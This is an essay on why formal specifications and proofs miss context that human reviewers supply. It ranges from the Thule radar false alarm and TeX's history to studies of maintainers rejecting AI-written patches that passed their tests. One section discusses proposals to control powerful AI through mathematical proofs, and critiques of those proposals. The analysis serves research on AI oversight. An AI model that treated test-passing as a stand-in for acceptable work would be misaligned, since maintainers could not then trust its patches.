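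Khrushchev's whereabouts would be purely contextual knowledge, a fact that no radar engineer would think of giving to a computer. But the warning system itself showed that impact points were missing, so a programmer could have written a rule that no alarm reaches level five without them, and a checker could have enforced it. The moonrise case is therefore excellent evidence that designers leave things out, but weaker evidence that only human knowledge of world affairs could have made up for the omission.

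Officers relied on a similar cross-check in November 1979, when NORAD's screens showed a full Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80* (2012) quotes former CIA director Robert Gates's account of that night. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard first of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. He was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems had detected no launches. Smith repeats the early explanation that an operator loaded a training tape by mistake. The later documents describe test software whose simulated attack reached the live display in a way that NORAD could not reproduce.

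### People also leave things out

Smith argues that people, like computers, think in simplified pictures of the world rather than seeing it as it is. He writes that "both people and computers are restrained by the same truths". Asking a person to decide within seconds whether to launch missiles should therefore, he argues, alarm us as much as letting a computer do so. He suggests slowing the weapons down.

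The moonrise incident supports him on this point. The engineers who forgot the moon when they wrote the requirement were specialists with time to think, and other specialists reviewed their plans. The officers judged the alarm correctly, but they had an actual event in front of them, with a detail that didn't fit. A code reviewer is usually in the engineers' position, because she has to imagine what could go wrong before anything has.

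Given time, people can revise their picture of a situation. Smith pointed out that we don't expect a soldier to follow orders blindly, and that a court martial may punish one who does. We want people to notice when their instructions no longer fit the situation. He doubted that anyone could simply program this ability into a computer, because people who have such a skill can't necessarily explain it. But he thought that a responsible person could still do the wrong thing, and that a responsible machine could too, if anybody ever built one.

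He put more trust in experience. People mostly accept a program because it has worked well for some time where they use it, and a proof is at best additional insurance. A simulation cannot replace this experience, because people build it from the same assumptions as the program. If the engineers at Thule had tested their software against simulated missiles, meteors and atmospheric effects, it might have passed every test.

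### The dispute over proving programs

Smith was joining an argument that was already some years old. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, which attacked the idea that proofs could do for software what they do for mathematics. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, finding errors along the way. Nobody would do this for a proof about a program, they said, because such proofs are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line specification to an automatic verifier and comes back to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED", which they thought he would have little reason to believe.

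That objection is weaker now than it once was. A proof checker is as thorough on a long proof as on a short one, and people who trust the checker don't have to read the proof. Hardly anybody can have read all 17 million lines of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, yet several independent checkers had accepted it soon after its release. The social process continued, though. Dozens of people compiled the proof for themselves, and others confirmed that the theorem at the end was the right one. They focused on the statement and the tools and left the individual steps to the machine.

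De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made a second argument, which took up less of their paper and has held up better. They observed that what people want from a program is informal while the program itself is formal, so the transition from one to the other must be informal too. A better checker doesn't remove this transition. Writing a formal specification moves it, so that it lies between what people want and the specification instead of between what people want and the code. This can still be a gain, because a good specification is often shorter and easier to judge than the code.

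In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the word "program" can refer either to a text that follows logical rules or to something that happens in a physical machine. Logic can establish facts about the text. But whether a particular machine will behave as the text prescribes depends on its physical parts, so people can find out only by observation, which never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that no one could verify a program in the second sense by proof alone.

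Ten computer scientists replied in a furious letter to the same journal, accusing Fetzer of attacking a parody of their field. The accusation was partly fair, since few people who prove programs correct believe that a proof rules out physical failures such as a power cut. Every branch of engineering applies mathematics to objects that fit it only approximately, and engineers still build reliable bridges. Fetzer's distinction is nevertheless correct, and later work has respected it. The seL4 developers have extended their proofs from the source code to the compiled binary on some processors, and they list correct hardware behaviour among their assumptions.

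Fetzer's gap is between the proof and the machine, while Smith's is between the proof and the machine's surroundings. Fetzer's has turned out to be easier to manage. Chip makers produce millions of copies of the same processor and publish detailed descriptions of how it should behave, so when one customer finds a mistake, all the others can benefit. A refund routine or a warning radar may be the only one of its kind, so its users may not have that help.

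One of the ten signatories was Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist. Her work on accidents led her to a conclusion close to Smith's, though she had no objection to mathematics. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that nearly all serious accidents involving software stem from flawed requirements, and hardly any from programmers failing to implement them. The requirements were incomplete or based on a mistaken idea of how the rest of the system behaved. Making software conform more reliably to such requirements does little for safety.

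NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. Investigators could not recover the wreck, but they thought the most probable cause was a false signal from the sensors that were supposed to detect the ground. The jolt of the legs unfolding high above the surface would have briefly triggered the sensors. The software would then have stored the signal, treated it as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. Engineers on the project knew that the legs could produce such signals, but the software requirements did not mention them.

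On the lander project, some people had the relevant knowledge, but it didn't reach the people who wrote the code. At Thule, by contrast, apparently nobody had thought of the moon. A reviewer who had worked on the lander's legs might well have caught the mistake, just as the reviewer in the refund example caught hers, but one who knew only software would probably have missed it. However, Leveson's finding about accidents describes systems whose makers had already removed most coding errors through expensive testing, and ordinary software still contains plenty of errors that a proof would exclude.

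### Proofs about AI in the physical world

The same dispute has returned over AI safety, where the stakes are higher. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed controlling powerful AI systems with mathematical proofs. They hoped, for example, for machines that provably cannot produce dangerous DNA. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a related plan in 2024, in which engineers would combine a formal model of the world with a formal safety specification and prove that an AI system meets the specification.

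Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has produced such a guarantee for a machine operating in the physical world. His best example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of faults in its own design, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut failures from about 50 missions in a hundred to about 40.

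For biological threats, he argues, we cannot build even the model of the world. Predicting exactly what a new virus will do to people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading group simulated a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate data about its starting point, but a multi-year effort by scientists at Google had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain.

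A reader of the essay objected that this is beside the point, because the proposal was for machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Such a machine needs only a list of forbidden sequences and a reliable comparison, so no one has to simulate a body. The objection is fair, and it makes the task far more practical. But even with this narrower proof, a machine that refuses everything on the list may still make a harmful virus that nobody has put on it, much as the Thule requirement covered meteors but not the moon.

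Dickson raises another difficulty that also applies to the narrower version. Even if the proof is flawless, the buyer still has to know that the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no hidden changes. This takes repeated inspections. The user of a chatbot on a distant server cannot check this at all.

Omohundro first replies that engineers can design systems so that their safety is provable. Nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, so the halting problem, which critics often bring up, is not an obstacle. He is right, and the same reasoning applies to Rice's theorem. He adds that an untrusted AI system could deliver each design with a proof, and a simple trusted checker could then decide whether to accept it. He also cites a forecast by several experts that AI systems would reach the level of a human PhD at proving theorems by 2026. AI systems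 have since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, so the forecast was, if anything, too cautious. But Dickson had never disputed that AI would help with proving. He expected the trouble to come earlier, when people have to describe the world and say what they want from it.

Dickson wrote that the natural sciences have nothing like a complete set of rules. Omohundro replies that they do, since the Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. Engineers also have formal descriptions of fluids, materials and circuits, and design rules for safe systems. Researchers have begun to translate some of this knowledge into Lean.

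Even if the basic laws of physics are complete, using them to predict how a bridge or a cell will behave takes a great deal of work. Physicists simplify at every stage, in ways that suit one problem and not another, and engineers measure instead where the calculation becomes too hard. Omohundro shows that a physical system can in principle be described formally, but Dickson shows that nobody had such a description, or was close to having one, for the systems that worry people most.

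The alarm at Thule suggests that physics is not the main obstacle. In 1960 engineers understood radio echoes, and astronomers could predict moonrise to the minute. Every law they needed was available in mathematical form, but they had not thought to account for the moon. A complete theory of physics would not have led them to consider it, because the same theory covers everything else in the sky.

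For this reason, the most defensible part of Omohundro's programme concerns systems whose surroundings people can limit. He wants software without security holes, cryptographic keys that stay secret and hardware that doesn't give away signals. He describes the goal as systems that adversaries "in a specified class" provably cannot break, but somebody has to specify that class. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could work out a secret key by measuring how long a device took to use it. In 1999 he and two colleagues published a way to do it by measuring the device's power consumption. If a designer had proved in 1997 that a chip was safe against every published attack, the proof would have been valid, but the chip would still have given away its key through its power consumption.

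## Why a reviewer's knowledge is hard to write down

Whether context is hard to write down, and how much that matters, depends on why it is missing. The reviewer in the refund example already knew the rule that her firm's specification lacked, but the chip designer in 1997 could not have looked up the attack that the proof missed.

### Unwritten, too expensive or impossible

People who say that something "can't be specified" may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that nobody has written it down, that writing it down would take more effort than it is worth, or that it cannot be written down at all.

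A single fact that a reviewer relied on and the specification omits is enough to show that some knowledge is unwritten. Showing that the knowledge is too expensive to write down requires estimates of the work involved and of the losses that the specification would prevent. The answer may differ between a hospital and a shop, and it may change when better tools arrive. Showing that no text could contain the knowledge requires an argument that covers every possible text. A failed attempt is not enough, because another team may succeed next year with more money.

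A reviewer's knowledge is also harder to write down for a checker, which needs a formula, than for a new colleague, who can use her common sense to understand a paragraph. Writers on this subject do not always make clear which reader they mean.

### Exceptions have no natural end

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, ran into this difficulty when he tried to express common sense in logic. For example, a rule for when people can cross a river in a rowing boat would have to require oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. However long the list of conditions gets, somebody can add to it. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

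McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, illustrates the difficulty with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. AI researchers usually describe each situation by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. One solution takes eleven crossings and starts 331, 220, 321, 300. A checker can easily confirm that every crossing is legal, but not that these triples describe the puzzle fairly.

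In McCarthy's story, somebody who hears the puzzle suggests walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge, which the puzzle doesn't rule out. If you exclude bridges, he suggests a helicopter and then a winged horse. When you tell him the intended solution, he objects that the boat may leak or have no oars. After you have dealt with that, he objects that a sea monster may swallow it. Smith's refrigerator contract has the same weakness, because it did not forbid firing projectiles.

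McCarthy's remedy is a form of reasoning called circumscription. Instead of listing every exception, the programmer writes a rule with one general exception:

cross(*b*) if there is no *x* such that prevents(*x*, *b*).

People can cross in boat *b* unless something prevents it. The program assumes that as few things prevent it as the known facts allow. If it has no facts about leaks, it concludes that people can cross in the boat. If someone adds that the boat has a leak, and the program has a rule that leaks prevent crossing, it withdraws the conclusion. In ordinary logic, a new premise never cancels an old conclusion.

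Circumscription shortens the list, but it makes the conclusion a guess. McCarthy wrote that it seems to be a rule of inference in puzzles, "while in life it is a rule of conjecture". By convention, a puzzle contains no complications that its author hasn't mentioned, but there is no such guarantee for a real river or radar station. The designers at Thule in effect reasoned by circumscription when they assumed that nothing distant would return an echo, but the rising moon returned one.

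It is easy to write down that a boat must not leak, but nobody can write down every such condition, and the reviewer doesn't have a complete list in her head either. McCarthy, discussing a river-crossing puzzle, points out that people think of the normal case first and usually don't consider bridges or sea monsters, let alone estimate how likely they are. The reviewer's advantage is that she will recognise a leak as a problem when she sees one, even if she has never thought about leaks before.

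Engineers can also narrow the problem by making the program refuse any input outside the conditions they considered. McCarthy regarded this as cheating, since he wanted programs to reason as people do, but it works well where a refusal does no harm.

### Skill outruns statement

Recognising what matters is a skill, and philosophers have long argued about whether people can put skills into words. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. A person could know every fact about juggling and still be unable to juggle. Ryle also argued that acting intelligently cannot always mean following rules, because people can follow a rule well or badly, so they would need a second rule for following the first, and so on forever.

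The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. Cyclists keep their balance by steering into a fall, and Polanyi worked out the rule they follow, which is that for a given angle of imbalance, the sharpness of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not help anyone to ride.

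But Polanyi did write the rule down, and engineers have since built computer-controlled bicycles that balance themselves. So knowledge can be tacit for the person who has it even if someone else can express it.

Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, put some of his own visual judgement into a formula when he wrote TeX, a program for typesetting books. Knuth (1989), in *The Errors of TEX*, explains how the program decides where to break the lines of a paragraph. It gives each line a number of demerits, *D*, and chooses the breaks with the lowest total. The badness *b* measures how loose or tight the spacing in a line is, and the penalty *p* applies to breaks in undesirable places, such as the middle of a word. For penalties of zero or more, he at one time used the formula

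*D* = (1 + *b* + *p*)².

Suppose TeX can set two lines in either of two ways:

| | First line | Second line | Total under this formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | *b* = 50, *p* = 100 | *b* = 0, *p* = 0 | 22,802 |
| Version B | *b* = 0, *p* = 100 | *b* = 100, *p* = 0 | 20,402 |

TeX would choose version B, although Knuth thought that it looked much worse. He changed the formula to

*D* = (1 + *b*)² + *p*²,

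which gives 12,602 for version A and 20,202 for version B.

To improve the formula, Knuth only had to notice a case where its result differed from his own judgement and then repair it. He didn't have to explain how he judges a page. Each repair put a little more of his judgement into the program, though he had already replaced an earlier formula and the new one surely doesn't contain everything that a good typographer knows. He could not have written this formula if someone had asked him at the start what makes a paragraph look good. He writes that he did not know what TeX should do until he could judge the look of its output.

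### Naur's programmers

The computer scientist Peter Naur argues in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding, and that code and documentation are secondary. Following Ryle, he calls this understanding a theory. People have a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

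He supports this view with two cases. In one, a group of programmers, group A, had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly larger language on a different computer and decided to build on group A's work. It received the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and a promise of personal advice. When group A reviewed group B's plans for the extensions, it saw instantly that in several major cases they made no use of facilities already in the compiler. Group B wanted to add patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity, and group A could propose simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years after these events, the original structure was still visible, but additions of many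 kinds had made it ineffective.

The other case concerns a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The producer's programmers, who installed it and diagnosed its faults, had worked on it full time for several years, since it was being designed. They relied almost entirely on the annotated code and what they already knew, and couldn't imagine any further documentation that would help them. Other programmers, who ran particular installations, had the documentation and full guidance from the producer. They still regularly ran into problems that the producer's programmers could easily solve, because they had not understood the documentation properly.

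Two anecdotes can't establish how common this is, and nobody tested whether a comparable group would do better with better documents. The experts' failure to think of useful documentation is also weak evidence, because they needed it least. But group A, like a good code reviewer, rejected plans that might have produced a working compiler, for reasons that group B had not found in a large set of documents.

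According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond what the documents contain. She can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, and what the program leaves out. She can justify the way each part is written. She can also respond sensibly to a change request, because she sees how the change resembles what the program already does.

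The refund routine shows why this last ability matters. Suppose the shop starts to accept gift cards and payments by phone. Neither appears in the formula *r*(card) ≤ *p*(card). The reviewer knows that the limit comes from the firm's agreement with its card processor, so she will see that it applies to a phone payment charged to a bank card but not to the shop's own gift card, even though that is also called a card. A programmer who knows only the formula could easily get both cases wrong.

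Naur thought that nobody can reduce such similarities to rules, and he compared them to the similarities between faces, tunes or tastes of wine. He concluded that the theory of a program "could not conceivably be expressed" and is "inextricably bound to human beings". In his terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory disbands, even if computers still run it. New programmers have to learn the theory by working closely with people who have it, as music students learn to play an instrument under supervision. He called it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documentation alone, and he advised new teams to discard a dead program and solve the problem afresh.

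He didn't hold to this entirely. A few lines later he describes such a revival as "at best costly", which implies that it isn't strictly impossible, and warns that the new team's theory may differ from the original. He may have meant that a new team can build a theory that works but can't be sure it is the same as the old one, which is much easier to believe.

Naur's comparison with faces is also dated. He was right that people can't state how they recognise a face, but a finite program text can do the job, since phones now unlock when they recognise their owner's face. The program's makers trained it on a great many examples instead of writing down criteria, and nobody can read a usable criterion off the resulting numbers. Such a program is still a poor specification, because the people concerned can't read it and agree to it.

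In an interview quoted in *Adding Methodological Testing to Naur's Anti-formalism* (2012), Naur described formal techniques as tools that are "applicable in some cases" but not basic.

### Whether a reader can get a theory from a text

The blogger codepoetics offers another reading of the compiler case in *Holding A Theory*, pointing out that the documentation discussed at length the very facilities that group B ignored. On this reading, the knowledge had been written down. Both groups had the same information, but group B had too much text and, unlike group A, didn't know which parts of it mattered. The blogger thinks that the developers of such a compiler could document the best ways to extend it and arrange the code so that newcomers learn from it.

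Miller, in *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs*, quotes Knuth as agreeing that programming is theory building but rejecting as "unproved" the claim that nobody can recover a theory from documentation. Knuth believed that better methods of documentation could "communicate everything necessary for the maintenance and modification of programs".

Knuth's own program, TeX, offers some support. He rewrote it in the early 1980s using WEB, his own system for structured documentation, and published the whole program so that other people could take it over and maintain it. Several dozen people read the code and made well-informed suggestions. One reader, Chris Thompson of Cambridge University, noticed that a rule for dividing up the last of the computer's memory sometimes used all of it at once. The rule met every condition that Knuth had set for it, so a proof based on those conditions would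 not have revealed the problem. But TeX was never a dead program in Naur's sense, because Knuth was still in charge of it, and for a year he met a group of volunteers every Friday to discuss the design.

Miller defends Naur by going back to Ryle, who compared having a theory to having a pen. Someone who has a pen is in a position to write, even when they aren't writing. Similarly, people who have mastered Euclid's theorems can use them to solve new problems and can answer objections, as well as recite them. Miller concludes that having the theory of a program means being able to explain and change it. A document is not an ability, so it cannot contain the theory.

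Miller is right that a text is not itself the ability to maintain a program. No book contains the ability to do geometry either, yet for some two thousand years people learned it from Euclid's book by working through the proofs and solving problems. Miller's point is therefore compatible with Knuth's claim that a good text can give readers what they need to maintain a program.

Miller also writes that having a theory is "something only a human can do", but his premises don't support this. Ryle described having a theory in terms of what the person is prepared to do. By that standard, anything that could explain a program, change it sensibly and answer objections would have its theory, whatever it was made of. People have to test a particular machine to find out whether it can do these things.

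Monperrus (2026) takes the opposite view in *Knowledge as Code*, describing executable code as Ryle's knowing how, written down in a form that runs. This is right in a limited sense, since the refund routine does pay refunds. But someone who has a theory in Ryle's sense can also explain why the limit on cards exists and work out whether a phone payment falls under it, which the routine can't do.

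Knuth's optimism doesn't fully carry over to formal specifications, because his documentation was for human readers, who can apply an explanation to a case its author never thought of. In the refund example, the comment "this limit comes from our agreement with the card processor" would probably be enough for a colleague who had to add phone payments. A conventional checker can't use the comment until somebody turns it into a formula.

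### Cases without an answer

So far the reviewer has known something that the specification lacked. Often, though, nobody knows what the program should do, because nobody has decided.

In 1977, Knuth discovered how much his specification for TeX left undecided. He had drafted the design in about a week, revised it thoroughly in July, and considered it reasonably complete. He left it with two graduate students, Frank Liang and Michael Plass, who were to write the program while he visited China. By mid-September they had a working prototype with about 15% of the language. When Knuth started to write the full program himself, he came across loose ends "every 15 minutes or so" and had to make important policy decisions at every turn. He estimated that the students would have needed hundreds of meetings of about half an hour to ask him about each one.

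Knuth calls these loose ends decisions, and he could not have written down decisions he had not yet made. Some of the loose ends, though, were probably tacit knowledge that he had failed to pass on.

Galois describes the same experience with paying clients. When a consultant asks whether a specification should allow a certain behaviour, the client has never thought about it. When the consultant explains that allowing it would mean permitting something else as well, the client doesn't know about that either, and asks how long this is going to take. The article also repeats the old observation that writing a specification uncovers most of the bugs in a system, which makes sense if writing one forces people to answer questions they had been able to avoid. A reviewer who comes across an undecided case has no answer to remember, so she can only decide it herself or ask someone with the authority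 to do so.

In other cases, people have given conflicting answers. Clients have handed Galois a two-slide presentation, a 7,000-page requirements document, or both. When the consultants find that the system does something the documents rule out, the client may reply that it doesn't matter, or that the firm changed it six months ago. A formal specification could be based on any of these documents, but it couldn't agree with all of them. Somebody has to choose, and better notation doesn't make that choice easier.

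What people want from a program also changes, partly because they use it. Knuth kept a log of every change to TeX, with 865 entries by September 1988. He counted them all as errors, but admitted that many were enhancements he could have declined to make. In the spring of 1978 he typeset about 250 pages of one of his books and recorded 29 bugs and 40 enhancements. After other people started using TeX, one of them, Guy Steele, suggested including a small programming language so that users could do calculations. Knuth firmly resisted the idea at first, but it later became a basic part of the system. No reviewer in 1977 could have known about these wishes, since most of them did not exist yet.

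People can still write a specification despite changes of this kind, but keeping it up to date takes a lot of work. They can also stop the changes, as Knuth did when he eventually declared TeX finished and promised to make hardly any changes apart from correcting bugs.

Facts about the world can also change, and programmers can guard against some of these changes. Monperrus gives the simplified example of a program that calculates radiation doses. It uses the rate at which water absorbs the radiation, which comes from a physics table and will stay the same, and the output of a particular treatment machine, which is measured and drifts over time. The program therefore includes a test that repeats the measurement and fails if the calculated dose is off by 2% or more. A similar test could work for the engine sensor in the earlier example, but no detector can measure whether a shop's customers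 still want what they wanted last year.

### Compilers, browsers and PDF

Mike Dodds, a researcher at Galois, argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* that for most systems the difficulty goes beyond cost. He believes that outside a few areas nobody can write a precise and coherent specification at all. The most useful formal specifications, he observes, tend to have five characteristics:

- They are mathematically clean.
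- People can easily reason with them.
- They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything outside it.
- The system's designers and users agree on them.
- They change little when the system changes.

A clear boundary keeps the list of exceptions short. Agreement and stability are what the clients with their slides and outdated documents lacked.

Compilers do well on all five. A compiler translates a program's text into machine code, and its main requirement can be stated in one sentence: the machine code must behave as the rules of the language require. Programmers and compiler makers mostly accept the same rules, and the rules are the same for a fast compiler as for a slow one. Researchers have already built a verified compiler, CompCert. Writing down the rules of a language is still a lot of work, though. In *Proofs in the Wild*, Dodds (2024) mentions a highly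 accurate formal description of C that took several person-years.

Nobody can say in one sentence what a web browser should do. Galois suggests that its real specification may be a collection of user stories, or descriptions of what people want to do with it. These are typically very hard to express formally. In his slides, Dodds ranks systems by how hard they are to specify. Cryptographic algorithms and operating systems are the easiest, and the only ones for which he knew of industrial examples. Document formats come next, followed by physical systems such as nuclear reactors, then browsers, AI tools for making chemicals, and finally general conversational AI.

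His most detailed evidence concerns the PDF document format, which should have been an easy case because it has a well-maintained standard and a huge number of existing files. Galois spent several years writing a formal specification of PDF as part of SafeDocs, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. The company designed a new language for the purpose, tested its work on millions of cases, and worked closely with the PDF Association, which maintains the standard. The finished specification neither matched what real PDF readers do nor defined what they should do.

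The cause was that people tend to blame their PDF reader when a file doesn't open. The makers of these programs therefore try to repair faulty files, and each does it slightly differently. In a large collection, some files clearly follow the standard and others are clearly malicious, but for most, Dodds and his colleagues could not say whether they were good or bad.

Suppose two reader programs display the same faulty file differently. A specification that prescribes a single result must contradict at least one of them. A specification that permits both results describes the programs accurately but is no use to anyone who wants to know which is right. In this sense, the specification Dodds was looking for is impossible, and more money for mathematicians would not help, because people have not agreed on which result is right, though they still could.

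Browser makers have done this for part of their problem. Web pages are full of mistakes, and browsers used to repair them in different ways. In 2004, browser makers began work on the HTML5 standard, which sets out step by step how a browser must read any page, however faulty. Its writers studied what existing browsers did and then settled the differences, and the major browsers now follow it. The work took years, and the standard covers only a small part of what a browser does, but it suggests that "impossible" is too strong for systems whose makers have a reason to agree.

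Dodds also considers whether engineers should begin every system with a rigorous formal specification, and doubts that the benefits would usually justify the effort. The programming blog Haskell for all gives one reason for that effort in its criticism of a specification document, written for AI coding agents, that is so detailed it reads like code. If a specification is as long as the program, people will find it no easier to judge. But *2026 call to arms* (2026), a paper from Cambridge, blames the poor state of software partly on developers who concentrated on code and neglected specification, and on badly aligned incentives. If that is right, many specifications are missing because of habit, and some would be worth writing even with the effort they take today.

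Dodds therefore has good evidence that specifications are missing and that most firms would not find it worthwhile to write complete ones. His evidence that writing them is impossible covers only systems where people have not decided or do not agree on what the system should do, and it doesn't show that anyone has knowledge that no text could express.

He uses compilers as his model of a system that suits specification, and Naur's best case is also about a compiler. The two are consistent because a formal specification of a compiler covers what the machine code must do, and group B's patches might have satisfied it completely. Group A's objection was about the compiler's structure and how hard it would be to change later. Naur notes that programmers can often make a change in many correct ways, some of which fit the program's theory while others spoil it. A team could have a perfect specification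 of what its compiler does and still need someone who can make objections like group A's.

Dodds ends by predicting that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want". This is plausible for clients who haven't decided what they want, since having a proof doesn't settle that question. It is less convincing for the card rule, which somebody at the firm already knew and would have told anyone who asked.

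## What human reviewers find and what they miss

The card rule protects the shop only if somebody who knows it reads the change, notices the problem and objects. Careful reviewers gather context before they judge a change, but we can't infer from that alone how often the context helps them find a fault that a checker would have missed.

### What review comments are about

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird compared what people at Microsoft hoped to gain from code review with what they got. They watched and interviewed 17 developers and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. In both surveys, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. The researchers sorted 570 review comments, and only 78 (14%) were about defects. Most of these concerned small slips in logic, such as a wrong condition. Six were about high-level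 problems and five about security. The largest group, with 165 comments, suggested improvements that had nothing to do with correctness, such as making the code more readable or removing unused parts.

Other researchers have found a similar imbalance. In 2009 Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius reported that about three quarters of the problems reviewers identified did not affect the program's visible behavior and instead concerned maintainability, meaning how easily people can understand and change the code later. Moritz Beller and colleagues found the same proportion in 2014 among the changes developers made during review in two open-source projects. The Microsoft figures look different mainly because they cover every comment, including questions and answers. If we count only improvements and defects, improvements make up about two thirds.

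A comment about maintainability can still depend on context. Group A made a good comment of this kind when it told group B that B's patches would spoil the compiler's structure. Many other maintainability comments are about layout and naming, which a formatting tool could handle. A senior developer at Microsoft had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems in the same code.

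Bacchelli and Bird think that reviewers find few deep defects because they often don't understand the change well enough. Questions and answers about what a change meant were the second most common type of comment, and interviewees said their main difficulty was understanding changes, especially the reasons for them. In the survey, programmers rated finding defects as the review goal that requires the most understanding.

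The programmers said that familiarity with the code made a big difference. Of the 873, 91% said they took longer to review files they didn't know, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle faults. File owners often went straight to the code without reading the description. Others read the description, ran the program, sent emails or, quite often, walked over to ask the author. These are the programmers' own impressions, but they suggest that only some reviewers have the advantage of context. A reviewer who has never worked on the refund system may have little more information about it than the checker has.

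### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passed its tests

A more direct way to measure what a check misses is to ask people whether they would accept code that has already passed it. *Research Update* (2025) describes a small trial of this kind by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. An AI agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the human author's tests, which the agent had not seen, in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code.

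Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three broke rules about formatting or types. One didn't do its main job properly, even though it had passed. The staff estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to repair a patch that had passed, while the original tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. (Maintainers are the people who look after a project and decide what goes into it.)

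Four patches are far too few for a reliable percentage, and the judges did not maintain either project. METR had read the tasks beforehand and believed that none required private information, since both projects discuss their work in public and document it well. A formatting tool could have caught some of the faults. The trial therefore shows that one set of tests left out a good deal, much of which was already in writing.

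METR (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale and with real maintainers. Four maintainers from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five AI models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025, had written for 95 problems. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives AI models real problem reports and grades their patches with tests. METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers did not know which patches were AI-written.

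The maintainers accepted 68% of those human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some did not solve the reported problem. Better tests could have exposed many of the faults in the last two groups, so these rejections are better evidence of weak tests than of faults that testing cannot catch. Complaints about quality are closer to the kind of judgement that reviewers are said to contribute.

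The comparison was also somewhat artificial. Each AI model had only one attempt, whereas a human author usually revises a patch after hearing the reviewer's objections. The maintainers could not run the project's usual automated checks. METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the faults.

The rejected human patches deserve as much attention as the AI ones, because other maintainers had once approved every one of them. Standards may have changed since then, and many of the objections were probably minor, because the maintainers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being acceptable. Still, reviewers are clearly fallible, and two competent people can disagree about the same patch without either being careless.

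Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has warned that tests in open-source projects often fit one particular solution, because people wrote them during a long conversation about a specific change. Such tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. This was rare in the maintainers' sample. They looked at failed patches for 27 problems, and METR found one problem where the grader had rejected a valid patch.

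The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AI models have improved a great deal since. A blogger at Entropic Thoughts reanalysed the data and argued that acceptance rates had stopped rising, because a flat line predicted them better than a rising one. Five models are too few to settle this. The blogger acknowledged that nobody had measured later models as carefully, so the analysis doesn't cover the models people use now.

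### Maintainers who wrote their standards down

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked maintainers to write down in advance what they would require, rather than to give verdicts. FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells an AI coding agent. More than 20 open-source developers prepared 150 tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each. Their criteria cover the code's behaviour, its tests, its style and whether the patch changes anything it shouldn't. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. These scores are already old, and Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, according to *FrontierCode 1.1*, Epoch AI's independent description of a revised version.

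One task shows why a maintainer may object to code that works. The task was to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. Users would see the same text either way. But if somebody later changed the function to write warnings to a file, the first line would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer had required correct use of the function before merging.

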